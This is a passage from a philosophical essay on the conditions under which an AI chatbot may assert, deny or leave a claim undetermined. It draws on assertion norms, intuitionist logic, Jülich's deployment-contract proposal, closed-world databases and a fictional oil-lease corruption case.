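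Mandelkern and Dorst also have answers to Williamson's evidence. If someone says he doesn't know what a friend will bring for dinner, but when pressed guesses "He'll get Indian", it would be absurd to ask how he knows. And "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" is no odder than "It's raining, but there's the tiniest chance that it isn't". If the oddness of the first sentence showed that assertion required knowledge, the oddness of the second would show that it required absolute certainty, and then hardly anyone could assert anything. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that a speaker need only act certain while making the assertion, though they admit they can't explain why such a rule would exist.

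Mandelkern and Dorst think speakers trade accuracy against informativeness. "He'll bring something" is almost certainly true but useless, while "He'll bring Indian" is riskier but more useful. How much risk is acceptable depends on the context. A shop assistant can say that the squash is in aisle 4 without being certain, but a witness under oath shouldn't just say what she thinks. Their view therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot may accuse a minister with 0.55 confidence. They count every communicative use of a declarative sentence as an assertion, including guesses and predictions, so part of their disagreement with Williamson may be about the word "assertion".

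Experiments with ordinary speakers do not clearly support either side. In *Winners and Losers in the Folk Epistemology of Lotteries*, John Turri and Ori Friedman (2014) found that people tend to deny that someone knows her ticket lost if she is relying on the odds, but tend to say she knows if she heard the result on the news. This fits the contrast in Blue Bus. But Turri and Friedman asked about knowledge, so their results bear on what people may *say* only if assertion requires knowledge.

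Studies disagree about whether a speaker may assert something false that she has good reason to believe. In Turri's *The Test of Truth* (2013), most participants said that a speaker should not assert something false, even on good evidence. Kneer (2018), in *The Norm of Assertion: Empirical Data*, found instead that knowledge was a poor predictor of what people thought a speaker could assert, and that a justified belief was enough even if it was false. The word "should" may explain some of the conflict, because it can mean what would be best given all the facts or what is reasonable given the speaker's evidence. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, agrees with Kneer and argues that the rule people actually enforce requires neither truth nor knowledge. Such a rule suits AI systems better than Williamson's knowledge rule, because a system can check its grounds for a claim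 but can't check separately whether the claim is true.

### How far a threshold can go

A defender of the confidence account has three good replies, and the most natural is to require more confidence when the stakes are higher. Suppose the lottery prize is €1 million. If a chatbot says "your ticket lost", the holder may throw the ticket away. With a one in 1,000 chance of winning, that costs her €1,000 on average, whereas checking the result takes a minute. So the chatbot should withhold the answer, and we don't need a special rule about statistics to explain why. Greenberg offers support for this approach in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*. He argues that assertion is an action, so the ordinary rules about what we should and shouldn't do can explain why some assertions are wrong.

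This works for the lottery ticket but not for Blue Bus. If the market share gives a probability of 0.9 and the witness gives 0.85, any threshold low enough to allow the witness's claim also allows the statistical one. Raising the threshold blocks the witness's claim first, even though it is the one with the better case for being asserted.

The defender could say, with some justification, that errors from market-share evidence and errors from witnesses have different consequences. If Blue-Bus causes 90 of every 100 accidents that nobody sees, a court that relies on market share will make it pay for all 100. Its rivals will never pay and will have less reason to drive carefully. Witnesses' mistakes are more likely to fall on different companies. Likewise, if a chatbot calls every minister corrupt because 95% of them are, all its errors harm honest ministers, who can do nothing to avoid the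 accusation. A developer could build these differences into the error penalty. But the penalty would then depend on the kind of evidence behind the probability, so the system would have to keep track of its grounds as well as its confidence, which is most of what the warrant account requires.

The second reply is to score claims jointly. A chatbot could drop the weakest claims from its ten-claim report until the probability that all the remaining claims are true reached the threshold. This is a sensible rule for a single document. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend something similar for judges, arguing that the laws of probability help to keep findings of fact coherent, though they don't claim that probabilistic reasoning is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding. In the lottery, joint scoring with a threshold of 0.95 would let the chatbot say that at most 50 tickets lost, since 1 − 50/1,000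 = 0.95, but the chatbot would have no reason to choose one set of 50 over another.

Joint scoring also fails across conversations. If 1,000 people each ask about their own ticket, every conversation contains only one claim, and each claim passes the threshold. Scoring everything the chatbot says to everyone together would catch the problem, but it would also stop the chatbot from answering. Ten thousand independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9999, have only a 37% chance of all being true, and a popular chatbot makes far more claims than that every day.

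The third reply is to state the probability instead of the verdict. "Your ticket had a one in 1,000 chance of winning" is true of every ticket, so the chatbot can say it 1,000 times without contradicting itself. Smith likewise thinks we may be justified in believing that Joe very likely stole the television, but not that he stole it. This reply seems to meet the lottery objection in full, and it is often the best answer for a weather forecast or a medical risk. It works less well for accusations, because a hedged charge can still be taken as a verdict, and "there is a 95% chance that the minister took bribes" also hides the fact that the figure describes his predecessors. The chatbot would do better to say that 95% of previous ministers took bribes and that it has found nothing about this one, which leaves his guilt Undetermined. A chatbot can stop there, but a court has to convict or acquit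 and, as Ho explains, it acquits if guilt is neither proved nor disproved.

### Can an AI system assert anything?

All these rules were made for people, and some philosophers doubt that an AI system can make assertions at all. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion in *AI assertion*. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. A language model that has only been pretrained fails the first, because it has learned only to continue text. Further training for correctness may fix that, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model would still fail the second.

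Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, argue that sanctions work only if people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to the complaints, but they don't punish it. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, similarly argues that people who assert something publicly should stake some of their reputation on it.

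Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position and think that chatbots do something comparable to a toddler's *proto-assertion*. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and those only in part. Cappelen and Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) and expect that philosophers who set aside the specifically human features of assertion will find a version of it that fits machines.

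A chatbot might also speak for somebody else. If a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, the request is his, although she says the words. When a police department lets software issue traffic fines, the fines may likewise be the department's. In such *proxy assertion*, the rules apply to whoever is being spoken for, but Williams and Bayne point out that a general-purpose chatbot often speaks for no one. Nobody at the company that built it has considered the minister's case, let alone decided to accuse him.

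A rule for withholding doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can assert anything in the philosophers' sense. A citizen who reads "the minister took bribes" may believe it either way, and the damage to the minister is the same. Lackey's rule and Ho's test also carry over fairly easily, since they depend on what the evidence makes it reasonable to believe, not on what the speaker believes. Jülich treats the missing speaker as a reason for a stricter rule. A journalist can answer for a false story afterwards, through a correction or in court, but if nobody clearly answers for a chatbot's verdict, people need to be able to challenge its grounds when it gives the verdict.

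Even if a chatbot is an instrument, accuracy is not enough, because an instrument's reading must also depend on what it measures. A thermometer's reading depends on the air around it. A device that only printed the average temperature for the date would not be a thermometer, even if it were well calibrated. Jülich cites Saxena's *Assertion Without a Speaker* (2026) for the view that beliefs people acquire from language models are based on an instrument, not on testimony. Freiman (2023) rejects both descriptions, partly because reading an instrument means interpreting signs, whereas a chatbot's output is in ordinary language. But Saxena also observes, in a passage Jülich quotes, that nothing attaches "the address of a ground" to a language model's output.

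## What would entitle a system to assert a claim?

On the warrant account, a chatbot may say yes only if its grounds are good enough, but philosophers disagree about what counts as a ground. A reliable process for generating answers may be enough, or the chatbot may have to produce evidence for the specific answer, such as a bank record, that other people can check and dispute.

### Reliable processes and grounds that people can check

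Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, called reliabilism, the believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. A pedestrian with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming, even if she has never wondered how eyes work.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that shared knowledge needs reliable processes, but that somebody also has to understand the reasons. Everyone depends on processes they can't inspect. In Hila's example, commuters crossing a bridge trust engineers, who themselves trust equations. Similarly, a student can believe that there are infinite numbers of different sizes because mathematicians are reliable, but only someone who follows the proof can justify the belief. In Hila's view, language models reliably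 pass on what people have already worked out, but have no access to the reasons it is well founded.

Even if Hila is right, a chatbot could supply grounds for other people to check. A proof that passes a proof checker is a good ground for a theorem whether or not the model that wrote it understands the theorem. Likewise, an authenticated bank record is a good ground for saying a payment took place.

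Jülich asks what would entitle even a *reliable* chatbot to answer, and argues that people who are expected to rely on a verdict must be able to identify and challenge its grounds. Reliability alone doesn't let them do this. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers about politicians are right, and it says that a minister took bribes. If the minister asks what he is supposed to have done and hears only that the chatbot is usually right, he has nothing to answer. But if it cites a transfer to his account on 3 March, he can produce the contract for the house he sold that day.

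It is also unclear which answers to count when measuring reliability. The chatbot may be right 99% of the time about politicians and 70% of the time about accusations of crime, and its answer about the minister belongs to both groups. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and reliabilists haven't agreed on a solution.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) narrows the question to a single recommendation and proposes a "reliance certificate" based on four tiers of behavioural tests. The certificate shows whether the recommendation lacks support in the user's situation, has support only in some more specific versions of it, has support throughout it, or keeps that support beyond it. This is more useful than an average accuracy rate, especially for advice that nobody can yet check against a right answer. But the minister would learn from it only how well the accusation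 held up in tests of the model, not what he was supposed to have done.

### Commitment and entitlement

Robert Brandom made challenges central to his account of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A speaker who asserts something is *committed* to whatever follows from it, and she has to justify it if somebody has good reason to object. She can be committed to a claim without being *entitled* to it, as a gossip is when he invents a story about a minister. If she is entitled, her listeners may repeat the claim and send anyone who objects back to her.

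Brandom also defines two claims as incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. If a newspaper reports that the minister spent all Tuesday in Rome, it isn't entitled to report that he collected cash in Paris that afternoon.

For Brandom, a speaker can defend an assertion by giving reasons, deferring to somebody else or showing that she is a reliable observer. Reliability therefore matters, but only as part of a defence that others can examine. Michael Dummett asked whether the way people use sentences can explain what they mean, and Hale and Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, say Brandom's work answers this challenge more thoroughly than any other living philosopher's. More recently, Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* applies his approach to language models. A model can refer to a real minister and still say something false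 about him, so Poibeau thinks researchers should pay more attention to commitment and accountability than to whether a model's words refer.

Brandom's account is hard to apply to a chatbot because listeners need a speaker they can take objections to. Butlin and Viebahn doubt that anyone can sanction a chatbot the way people sanction each other. Brandom also lets speakers take many claims for granted until somebody challenges them, which is sensible among people who will be around to answer. For chatbots in high-stakes matters, Jülich instead requires the grounds to be available before the chatbot says yes or no.

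### Showing which one

Jülich takes the demand for grounds from intuitionist mathematics. For an intuitionist, to assert a statement is to have a proof of it, and the proof must have the right form:

- A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" contains a proof of A or a proof of B, and shows which of them it proves.
- A proof of "there is an x with property P" produces such an x.
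- A proof of "not A" shows that any proof of A would lead to a contradiction.

A standard example shows how much the rules exclude. Are there irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational? Let c be √2 raised to the power √2. If c is rational, then a = b = √2 is a suitable pair. If c is irrational, take a = c and b = √2, because c raised to the power √2 is √2 squared, which is 2. A classical mathematician concludes that a suitable pair exists. An intuitionist replies that the argument hasn't produced one, since it doesn't tell us whether c is rational. (Other proofs do produce a pair.)

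Intuitionists usually accept an "or" statement if they have a method guaranteed to show which half is true. They can say that the billionth digit of π is even or odd, because a computer can calculate that digit. But without such a method they don't assert "p or not p". They resemble someone who uses Kleene's logic in this respect, except that an intuitionist always denies the contradiction "p and not p".

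### Jülich's contract

Jülich separates a claim about the world, such as "the minister took bribes", from the question of whether a system may treat that claim as settled. Before anyone uses the system, a *deployment contract* fixes how to answer the second question. Jülich writes it as

C = ⟨Σ, R, t_int, B, N; S, τ, t⟩

| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ | Scope | The officials, acts and payments that the system covers |
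| R and t_int | Rules for checking the machine's work, and the version of the system | The calculations that an auditor will accept |
| B and N | Limits on computation and on attempts to narrow an estimate | One minute and ten attempts |
| S | The public standard of evidence | What counts as serious corruption, and which records can establish it |
| τ | Any numerical thresholds | The smallest payment that counts |
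| t | The state of the public record | Everything published by 1 June |

Apart from the idea of a smallest payment, the examples are only illustrations. But they show that two chatbots with the same model can properly give different answers if their contracts differ, and that a chatbot can properly change its answer when the public record changes.

A certificate has a machine side and a public side. The machine side contains results that an auditor can recompute, such as upper and lower bounds on the size of a payment. The public side cites records, testimony or official findings, and shows where they came from, why they apply to this case and how someone could dispute them. A citizen who doubts a calculation can ask an auditor to repeat it, but one who doubts that a document deserves any weight must go to the courts, hearings or audits that gave it that weight. Not every check has to be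 open to the public. Jülich allows an institution to inspect confidential records on the public's behalf.

To support an answer, a certificate has to meet three conditions:

- It is *checkable* if an auditor can verify it under the declared rules. A model's unexplained feeling that the minister is guilty isn't checkable.
- It is *adequate* if its grounds also meet the contract's requirements on official standing, scope, origin, relevance to the case and openness to challenge. An auditor may be able to add up the payments in a leaked spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet isn't adequate if nobody has authenticated it.
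- It is *forcing* if it settles the question. Authenticated records that cover only half of the minister's accounts may be checkable and adequate without settling how much he received.

The requirement of relevance to the case presumably excludes base rates, such as the 95% of previous ministers who took bribes.

The chatbot may say yes if there is an adequate, forcing certificate for "yes" and none for "no", and it may say no in the opposite case. Otherwise it must return Undetermined. Jülich calls this the uniqueness condition. A single newspaper report was enough to mark a claim True on Belnap's computer, but here it would first have to qualify as a ground under the contract.

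For numbers, the rule uses a certified interval from ℓ to u and a threshold τ:

- If ℓ ≥ τ, the number meets the threshold.
- If u < τ, it doesn't.
- Otherwise the comparison is Undetermined.

Under a similar rule, a system choosing between several labels may select one only if the lower bound of that label's score is above the upper bound of every other label's score. If "malignant" scores between 0.6 and 0.8 and "benign" between 0.3 and 0.65, the intervals overlap, so the system may not choose "malignant" even though both of its bounds are higher.

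If each new interval lies inside the last, further narrowing can't undo a comparison that is already settled. Answers that rest on public findings are less stable, because if a court withdraws a finding, the chatbot has to withdraw any answer that rests on it. Jülich also notes that this is closer to rules of assertion that require justification than to Williamson's knowledge rule.

### The secretary and the oil leases

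Jülich imagines a cabinet secretary, Brat Fable, who controls the leasing of federal oil reserves. A journalist reports that he leased valuable reserves on very favourable terms, and rumours spread that oil executives gave him loans and gifts. Citizens ask a chatbot called Tooth Social whether he engaged in serious corruption when he awarded the leases. The story is loosely based on the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, and Jülich doesn't propose building such a system to hand down legal verdicts.

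The declared standard breaks "serious corruption" into separate requirements. Later, a congressional committee publishes a report based on subpoenaed documents, letters and sworn testimony.

| Requirement | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Fable held the office | Established by authenticated records | Established |
| He awarded the leases | Established by authenticated records | Established |
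| He received a benefit | Open: the transfer documents are incomplete | Established by subpoenaed transfer records |
| The leases were below market value | Open: no sufficient valuation | Established by lease valuations |
| The benefit was worth at least $500,000 | Open: between $300,000 and $800,000 | Established: between $760,000 and $840,000 |
| He gave the leases in exchange for the benefit | Open: no official finding | Established by the committee's finding |

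At first the chatbot has to return Undetermined, because under the first certified interval the true value could be $300,000, which would be too small. A system that relied on a single best estimate would have used the midpoint, $550,000, and said that the benefit was large enough. Even a precise figure wouldn't have justified a yes, because nothing yet showed that the money had bought the leases. The committee's finding shows that it had, and the new records resolve the remaining uncertainty, so the chatbot may now say yes.

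The upper bound rises from $800,000 to $840,000 between the two dates, although narrowing an interval should never raise its upper bound. Jülich explains that the subpoenaed records led to a new valuation. Each interval is sound for the records that existed when the system calculated it.

All the requirements have to hold for the same official, act and benefit. A $760,000 payment from one company and a cheap lease for another would not together count as corruption under this standard. The chatbot has to produce the particular exchange that makes Fable corrupt, which is the intuitionist rule for "there is". It can't answer no just because it has failed to find one, and the conditions for answering no are much harder to meet.

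A citizen can accept everything the committee found and still ask why the threshold is $500,000. The question matters because other thresholds would change the answer. At $250,000, the first interval would already have settled the amount. At $800,000, even the second interval would not settle it, and the chatbot would still return Undetermined after the committee's report. Nobody could raise this objection if the threshold were hidden in a model's training.

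The certificate can still involve probability. Jülich allows the machine side to include statistical guarantees, such as those from conformal prediction, if the contract specifies what may be concluded from them. Jülich accepts that the strength of a verdict depends on the kind of guarantee behind it. Suppose the valuations of the leases and of the benefit each come from a method that is right 95% of the time. The chance that both are right may be as low as 90%, just as a long report can be less probable than each of its claims. A carefully written contract would therefore limit the error for the whole answer as well as for each part.

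### One of two officials

Suppose that two officials, Ames and Burke, are the only people with access to a safe. Authenticated records show that a company left a bribe there and that exactly one of them took it, but nothing shows which. With a threshold of 0.9, the verdicts are:

| Rule | "Ames took it" | "Burke took it" | "Ames or Burke took it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene's logic, with U for anything unsettled | U | U | U |
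| Probability threshold | Withhold, at 0.5 | Withhold, at 0.5 | Assert |
| Ordinary standards of evidence | Withhold | Withhold | Assert |
| Strict intuitionist rule | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

None of the four rules allows an individual accusation against Ames or Burke, and they differ only in the last column. An investigator would surely say that one of the two took the money. She would question both and leave everyone else alone.

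The probability threshold gives the same answer as she does here, but with 20 suspects it would lead to the lottery paradox. Each suspect would have a 0.95 probability of being innocent, so the chatbot would clear all 20 while also saying that one of them took the money.

Kleene's logic leaves the last column open for the same reason as in the hidden stamp puzzle. The strict intuitionist rule leaves it open because the records about the safe don't prove the claim about Ames or the claim about Burke.

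Dummett, who defended intuitionist logic, saw that this was awkward outside mathematics. In his example, Captain Hardy might have heard the dying Admiral Nelson say either "Kismet, Hardy" or "Kiss me, Hardy" without being able to tell which. Hardy's evidence supports the "or" sentence directly, and he didn't once have better evidence for one half and then lose it.

An intuitionist might reply that a method for finding out who took the money is enough. If there are clear fingerprints on the safe, and testing them would certainly identify the thief, the chatbot can already say that Ames or Burke took the money. But if somebody wipes the safe clean before the test, the method is lost and the chatbot would have to withdraw its statement, even though the evidence that one of them did it is as good as before. That seems wrong to me as an account of evidence, whatever its merits in mathematics.

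*Knowledization* (2026) offers a rule that gives the investigator's answer. A system may assert a claim only if the claim has the same value in all the cases that can't be told apart using the observations. As with the hidden stamp, the system may therefore assert the "or" sentence but neither of its halves.

As a rule about evidence, the intuitionist requirement is too strict for this case. A newspaper might still decide not to print "Ames or Burke took the bribe" because it puts an innocent person under suspicion. That is a worry about harm, so a chatbot that withheld the sentence for that reason would be refusing rather than abstaining.

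Jülich's scheme could drop it without losing much. The uniqueness condition compares the certificates for a claim with those for its negation, and would still leave "Ames took it" Undetermined. A contract could treat "one of the two took it" as a separate claim and accept the records about the safe as a certificate for it.

### Rules for presenting claims and weighing sources

Two other proposals from 2026 would also regulate what AI systems put forward, but at different points. Wu's *From capability to assertability* is about regulating how claims reach people through language models. Its title describes a shift, which Jülich also makes, from what a model can get right to what it may assert. Jülich cites Wu on two limits of such regulation: abstention can affect some groups more than others, and a rule about when a model may assert something can't make the public standards behind it legitimate.

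*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) starts earlier, with how a system weighs evidence before it answers. It proposes an "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit rules for how AI systems form and express beliefs, and pays particular attention to how much the source of a claim should matter. In a preregistered study, Loi gave models the same arguments under different names. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were almost the same (0.742 and 0.721). A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its ratings, so the effect depended on the combination of source and argument.

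A smaller, exploratory audit suggests that models have no settled rule for such cases. When an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt was attributed to a Social Democrat, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating from 0.65 to 0.60, on the grounds that the position seemed out of character. In another run, an argument for reforming the limit was attributed to a fiscal conservative, who was also arguing against type, and the model raised its rating from 0.65 to 0.75 on the grounds that such a change of mind seemed significant. The audit can't show what caused the changes, partly because the model saw the names one after another in a single conversation.

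A model can ignore the source of a mathematical proof because anyone can inspect the proof, but most claims about the world rest partly on testimony, so Loi doesn't conclude that models should ignore sources. If Fable's own party controls the committee and the committee still finds against him, the finding is more convincing than the same words from his opponents, provided the members really sacrificed something by making it. Loi's constitution has eight principles, which include giving credit for such sacrifices, showing where claims come from and responding to challenges with reasons. The test for any rule is whether people who want to keep shared inquiry working could reasonably reject it.

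Loi contrasts this "Liberal" approach with a "Platonic" one, on which claims earn belief because approved methods, sources or institutions have certified them. Jülich's contract looks rather Platonic. It declares in advance which findings are eligible, and an eligible finding from Fable's allies has the same standing as one from his enemies. In Jülich's defence, the contract is public and people can contest the list of eligible sources. It also gives the same answer whenever the standard and the record are the same, whereas Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same constitution and reach different conclusions. Such disagreement may be fine on an essay question, but it would be a serious weakness when the question is whether a named person is corrupt. Loi also defers turning the principles into standards that an auditor could apply.

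The two proposals could work together. Loi wants systems to assess separately whether an argument is good, whether its source is credible and whether the source made it. Those assessments could help the people who write a contract decide which findings should count, and the contract would then apply their decision to everyone in the same way.

### Cost, free text and captured institutions

The most practical objection is that certificates are too hard to produce. One way to certify a neural network's output is to feed in a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, how much the output could change. In a large language model, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. If each of 80 layers only doubled its width, the final range would be about 10²⁴ times as wide as the first. Jülich concedes that these bounds are uninformative for very large models, and suggests substitutes such as conformal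 prediction and evidence retrieved from documents. Many questions don't need such a calculation. For example, a system can confirm that Fable held office by looking him up in an authenticated register.

The limits on computation keep costs down, but a company that wants to avoid awkward questions can set them so low that the system never finds a certificate and always returns Undetermined. Jülich proposes that outside auditors should be able to inspect these settings, and that the company shouldn't be able to change them freely. This seems workable for a benefits office or a court register. For a general chatbot that answers millions of questions a day, certificates will probably make sense only for a small class of serious claims.

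But before the contract can apply, the system has to find those claims in ordinary prose. A chatbot might write, "The secretary's friends did remarkably well out of the leases, and he bought a ranch that spring." Neither half states that he was corrupt, but most readers will conclude that he was. Jülich acknowledges that the guarantee covers an insinuation only if the system recognises it. If the system can't tell which claim a passage makes, it must return Undetermined. In the near term, developers could avoid much of the problem by making the chatbot answer through fixed forms or templates.

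That restriction matters because people use chatbots largely for free conversation. *Knowledization* has the same limitation. Its experiment used a grammar of five sentence templates, and its guarantees hold only if the system has linked each claim to the right people and records. Jülich adds that a chatbot can also mislead through its tone or its choice of facts, which certificates don't check. For example, a chatbot could mention every accusation against one party and none against the other, and still have a valid certificate for each sentence.

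Jülich says that mathematics can't tell us whether $500,000 is the right threshold, and leaves the choice to legal, democratic or professional bodies, which must defend the threshold that the machine applies. This is reasonable where such a body exists. The law defines bribery, for example, and a medical association can define a diagnosis. But no public body has defined "serious corruption" for chatbots. Unless one does, either the company must write the standard itself, which gives it the power Jülich wants to deny it, or the chatbot must leave the question open. The chatbot could still answer narrower questions for which standards exist, such as whether a court has convicted Fable of bribery.

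Jülich finds the objection about corrupt institutions hardest to answer. If Fable's enemies had captured the committee, its finding might still qualify under the contract, and the chatbot would repeat a false accusation with a valid certificate attached. The committee could also distort the valuation by releasing only the records that made the payments look large. Jülich admits that the contract can't detect any of this. It can still show that the answer depends on the committee, so that people know what to challenge. But they need an independent press and working courts to challenge it successfully, and a country with a captured committee may be short of both.

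In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) describe public assertions as resting on chains of testimony, inference, official certification and trust, and argue that people have incentives to distort or invent information for private gain. If chatbots repeated whatever an eligible committee found, control of that committee would become more valuable, and more people would try to get it.

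Capture can also work in the other direction. Fable's allies could keep the committee from ever reporting. The declared standard requires an official finding to link the money to the leases, so the chatbot would return Undetermined indefinitely, even if a newspaper had published letters in which Fable named his price. A better contract would also accept authenticated letters as grounds for asserting the link. It could also require findings from two bodies appointed by different people, which would make a false accusation harder to arrange but would leave more true accusations Undetermined.

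## When may a system answer "no" instead of leaving the question open?

If the committee never reports, Fable's supporters can point out that nobody has shown he was corrupt and demand that the chatbot answer "no". This kind of reasoning is sometimes sound. For example, a traveller who finds no flight to Toulouse in an airline's timetable rightly concludes that the airline doesn't fly there. Whether the reasoning is sound in Fable's case depends on what "no" means and what the records cover.

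### Three meanings of "no"

Someone who answers "no" when asked whether Fable was corrupt may mean that he wasn't, that nobody has shown that he was, or that she won't commit herself to the claim, whatever her reason. She is denying the claim only in the first case.

The logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1919 that "no" is just a way of asserting a negation. Suppose that if the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit the murder. Was he in Berlin? No. So he didn't commit it. Frege thought this reasoning worked only if "no" meant "he was not in Berlin", because only then does the answer match the "if" clause. Timothy Smiley replied in *Rejection* (1996) that saying "no" is an act of its own with its own rules of inference. For example, someone who accepts "if p then q" and rejects q should also reject p. Incurvati and Smith (2009), in *Rejection and valuations*, set out his view in a notation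 that Ian Rumfitt introduced in 2000:

- +P asserts P.
- −P rejects P.
- +not-P asserts the negation of P.

Asserting not-P and rejecting P are different acts, but Smiley's rules allow a speaker to infer each from the other. They also allow her to infer the assertion of P from the rejection of not-P. A chatbot that followed these rules and answered "no" to "Is it true that the minister took no bribes?" would be committed to saying that he took some. Rumfitt used a system of this kind to defend classical logic, but *Some Comments on Ian Rumfitt's Bilateralism* (Kürbis, 2016) constructs an intuitionist version that meets the same requirements.

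Ordinary speakers also use "no" more weakly. Incurvati and Schlöder (2017), in *Weak Rejection*, take one example from the philosopher Paul Grice. Asked whether X or Y will win an election, someone answers, "No, X or Y or Z will win." She isn't predicting that X and Y will lose. Likewise, "No, not as far as I know" is a reasonable reply to "Will there be a seminar talk tomorrow?", and it doesn't say that there won't be one. To reject a claim weakly, on this account, is to decline publicly to commit oneself to it. If □A means that the speaker is committed to A, the three acts are:

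| Act | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Assertion | □A |
| Denial | □¬A |
| Weak rejection | □¬□A |

A speaker can't coherently assert and deny the same claim, but she can weakly reject both the claim and its negation. A chatbot does something very close to this when it returns Undetermined. She can also weakly reject "Ames took the bribe" and "Burke took the bribe" while asserting that one of them did. Weak rejections still support some inferences. For example, if Franz always attends the seminar, and he isn't here as far as I know, then there is no seminar as far as I know.

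A bare "no" from a chatbot sounds like a denial. Incurvati and Schlöder compare it to "I don't believe it will rain", which people usually understand as "I believe it won't". They rely on their own judgement of examples, not an experiment, but it seems right. A chatbot that has merely found no evidence of bribery should therefore not answer "no". Adding "not as far as I know" cancels the denial, but a citizen who repeats the answer may leave that part out. A court's "not guilty" carries a similar risk, because it may mean only that the prosecution failed to prove its case. Jülich therefore requires any rule for denying a claim to distinguish an acquittal from a lack of evidence, and both from actual innocence.

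### When a missing record means "no"

Databases often treat missing facts as false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this the *closed-world assumption*. In his example, an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, so he concludes that it doesn't. Under the *open-world assumption*, the question would stay open, because nothing in the database rules out the connection.

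The closed-world assumption removes the need to store negative facts. In another of Reiter's examples, a school has four teachers and three students, and the database lists four facts about who teaches whom. There are 12 possible pairs, so an open-world database would also need eight negative facts. Without them, a search for teachers who don't teach student B would return no one, even though two of the teachers don't. An open-world database for an airline with 200 flights and 100 possible destinations would need thousands of entries about where its flights don't go.

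A system can compute "no" answers by *negation as failure*, inferring "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark (1978) justifies this in *Negation as Failure* by treating the database as shorthand for a *completed* one, in which the listed ways for something to be true are the only ways. If an airline's timetable lists flights only to Paris and Rome, the completed version adds that the airline flies nowhere else.

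A system can safely answer "no" when its record is complete, meaning that if the claim were true, the record would show it. Any claim missing from such a record is false. The textbook section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a switch whose position isn't mentioned because it is down, not because nobody knows. We can expect an airline to list all its flights because it wants to sell tickets, but we can't assume that a record includes every bribe, because people who pay bribes want to hide them.

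The difference shows up in probabilities too. Let p be the probability that a claim is true before anyone checks, and r the share of true claims of that kind that get into the record. If the record contains no false entries, the probability that the claim is true after a search finds nothing is

p(1 − r)/(1 − pr)

Suppose the probability before the search, p, is 0.3. If the record includes 999 in every 1,000 true cases, an empty search lowers the probability to about 0.0004. If it includes only one in ten, the probability falls only to 0.28, so the empty search is very weak evidence of innocence.

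The closed-world assumption can even lead to a contradiction when the record is incomplete. In the case of the safe, nothing proves that Ames took the bribe or that Burke did, so a closed-world system would deny both claims, contradicting the record that one of them took it. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database where each rule has at most one positive conclusion, such as "all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals". But even a consistent database can give a wrong answer, because if it omits Fable's payments, the system will deny that there were any.

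Some sources are complete about only one subject. *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources*, by Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, proposes a way to represent which subjects a source covers completely, so that a system applies the closed-world assumption only to those. A national register of convictions may allow a chatbot to answer "no" when asked whether a court in that country has convicted Fable, but not when asked whether he took bribes. The 2023 survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* also covers statements of how many facts of a given kind there are. If a source states that Fable held three directorships and names all three, a chatbot can deny that he held a fourth.

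Programs can also distinguish the two kinds of "no". In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) added ordinary negation to a language that already had negation as failure, because the older language couldn't deal directly with incomplete information. In a standard example, a bus driver at a railway crossing needs the rule "cross if you can prove that no train is coming". The rule "cross if you can't prove that a train is coming" would let her cross without looking.

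### Why "no" can need more evidence than "yes"

One authenticated bribe proves the claim that some official took a bribe. To answer "no", a chatbot would have to rule out every official, every payer and every way of paying. With 20 officials and 50 companies, that means 1,000 pairs, before counting payments through relatives or foreign accounts.

Refuting every alleged bribe isn't enough either. If journalists report five suspicious payments to Fable and all five turn out to be innocent, there may still be a sixth. Under Jülich's scheme, a court's finding that the payments had nothing to do with the leases would justify a "no" only if it ruled out every exchange that would count as corruption under the declared standard.

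The asymmetry comes from the word "some", and it reverses for claims about "every". One lease sold below its market value disproves "every lease went for a fair price", but proving that claim requires checking every lease. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by setting a higher threshold for "no" than for "yes" on every question.

Jülich suggests that a chatbot should also consider allegations that each name a particular act and payment. To refute "Fable awarded this lease in exchange for that $760,000 payment", it's enough to prove that the payment never reached him or that somebody else awarded the lease. The wider question of whether he was corrupt could stay open. This seems better for the accused, who can answer a specific charge, although his enemies could keep producing new ones.

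### When a score falls below the threshold

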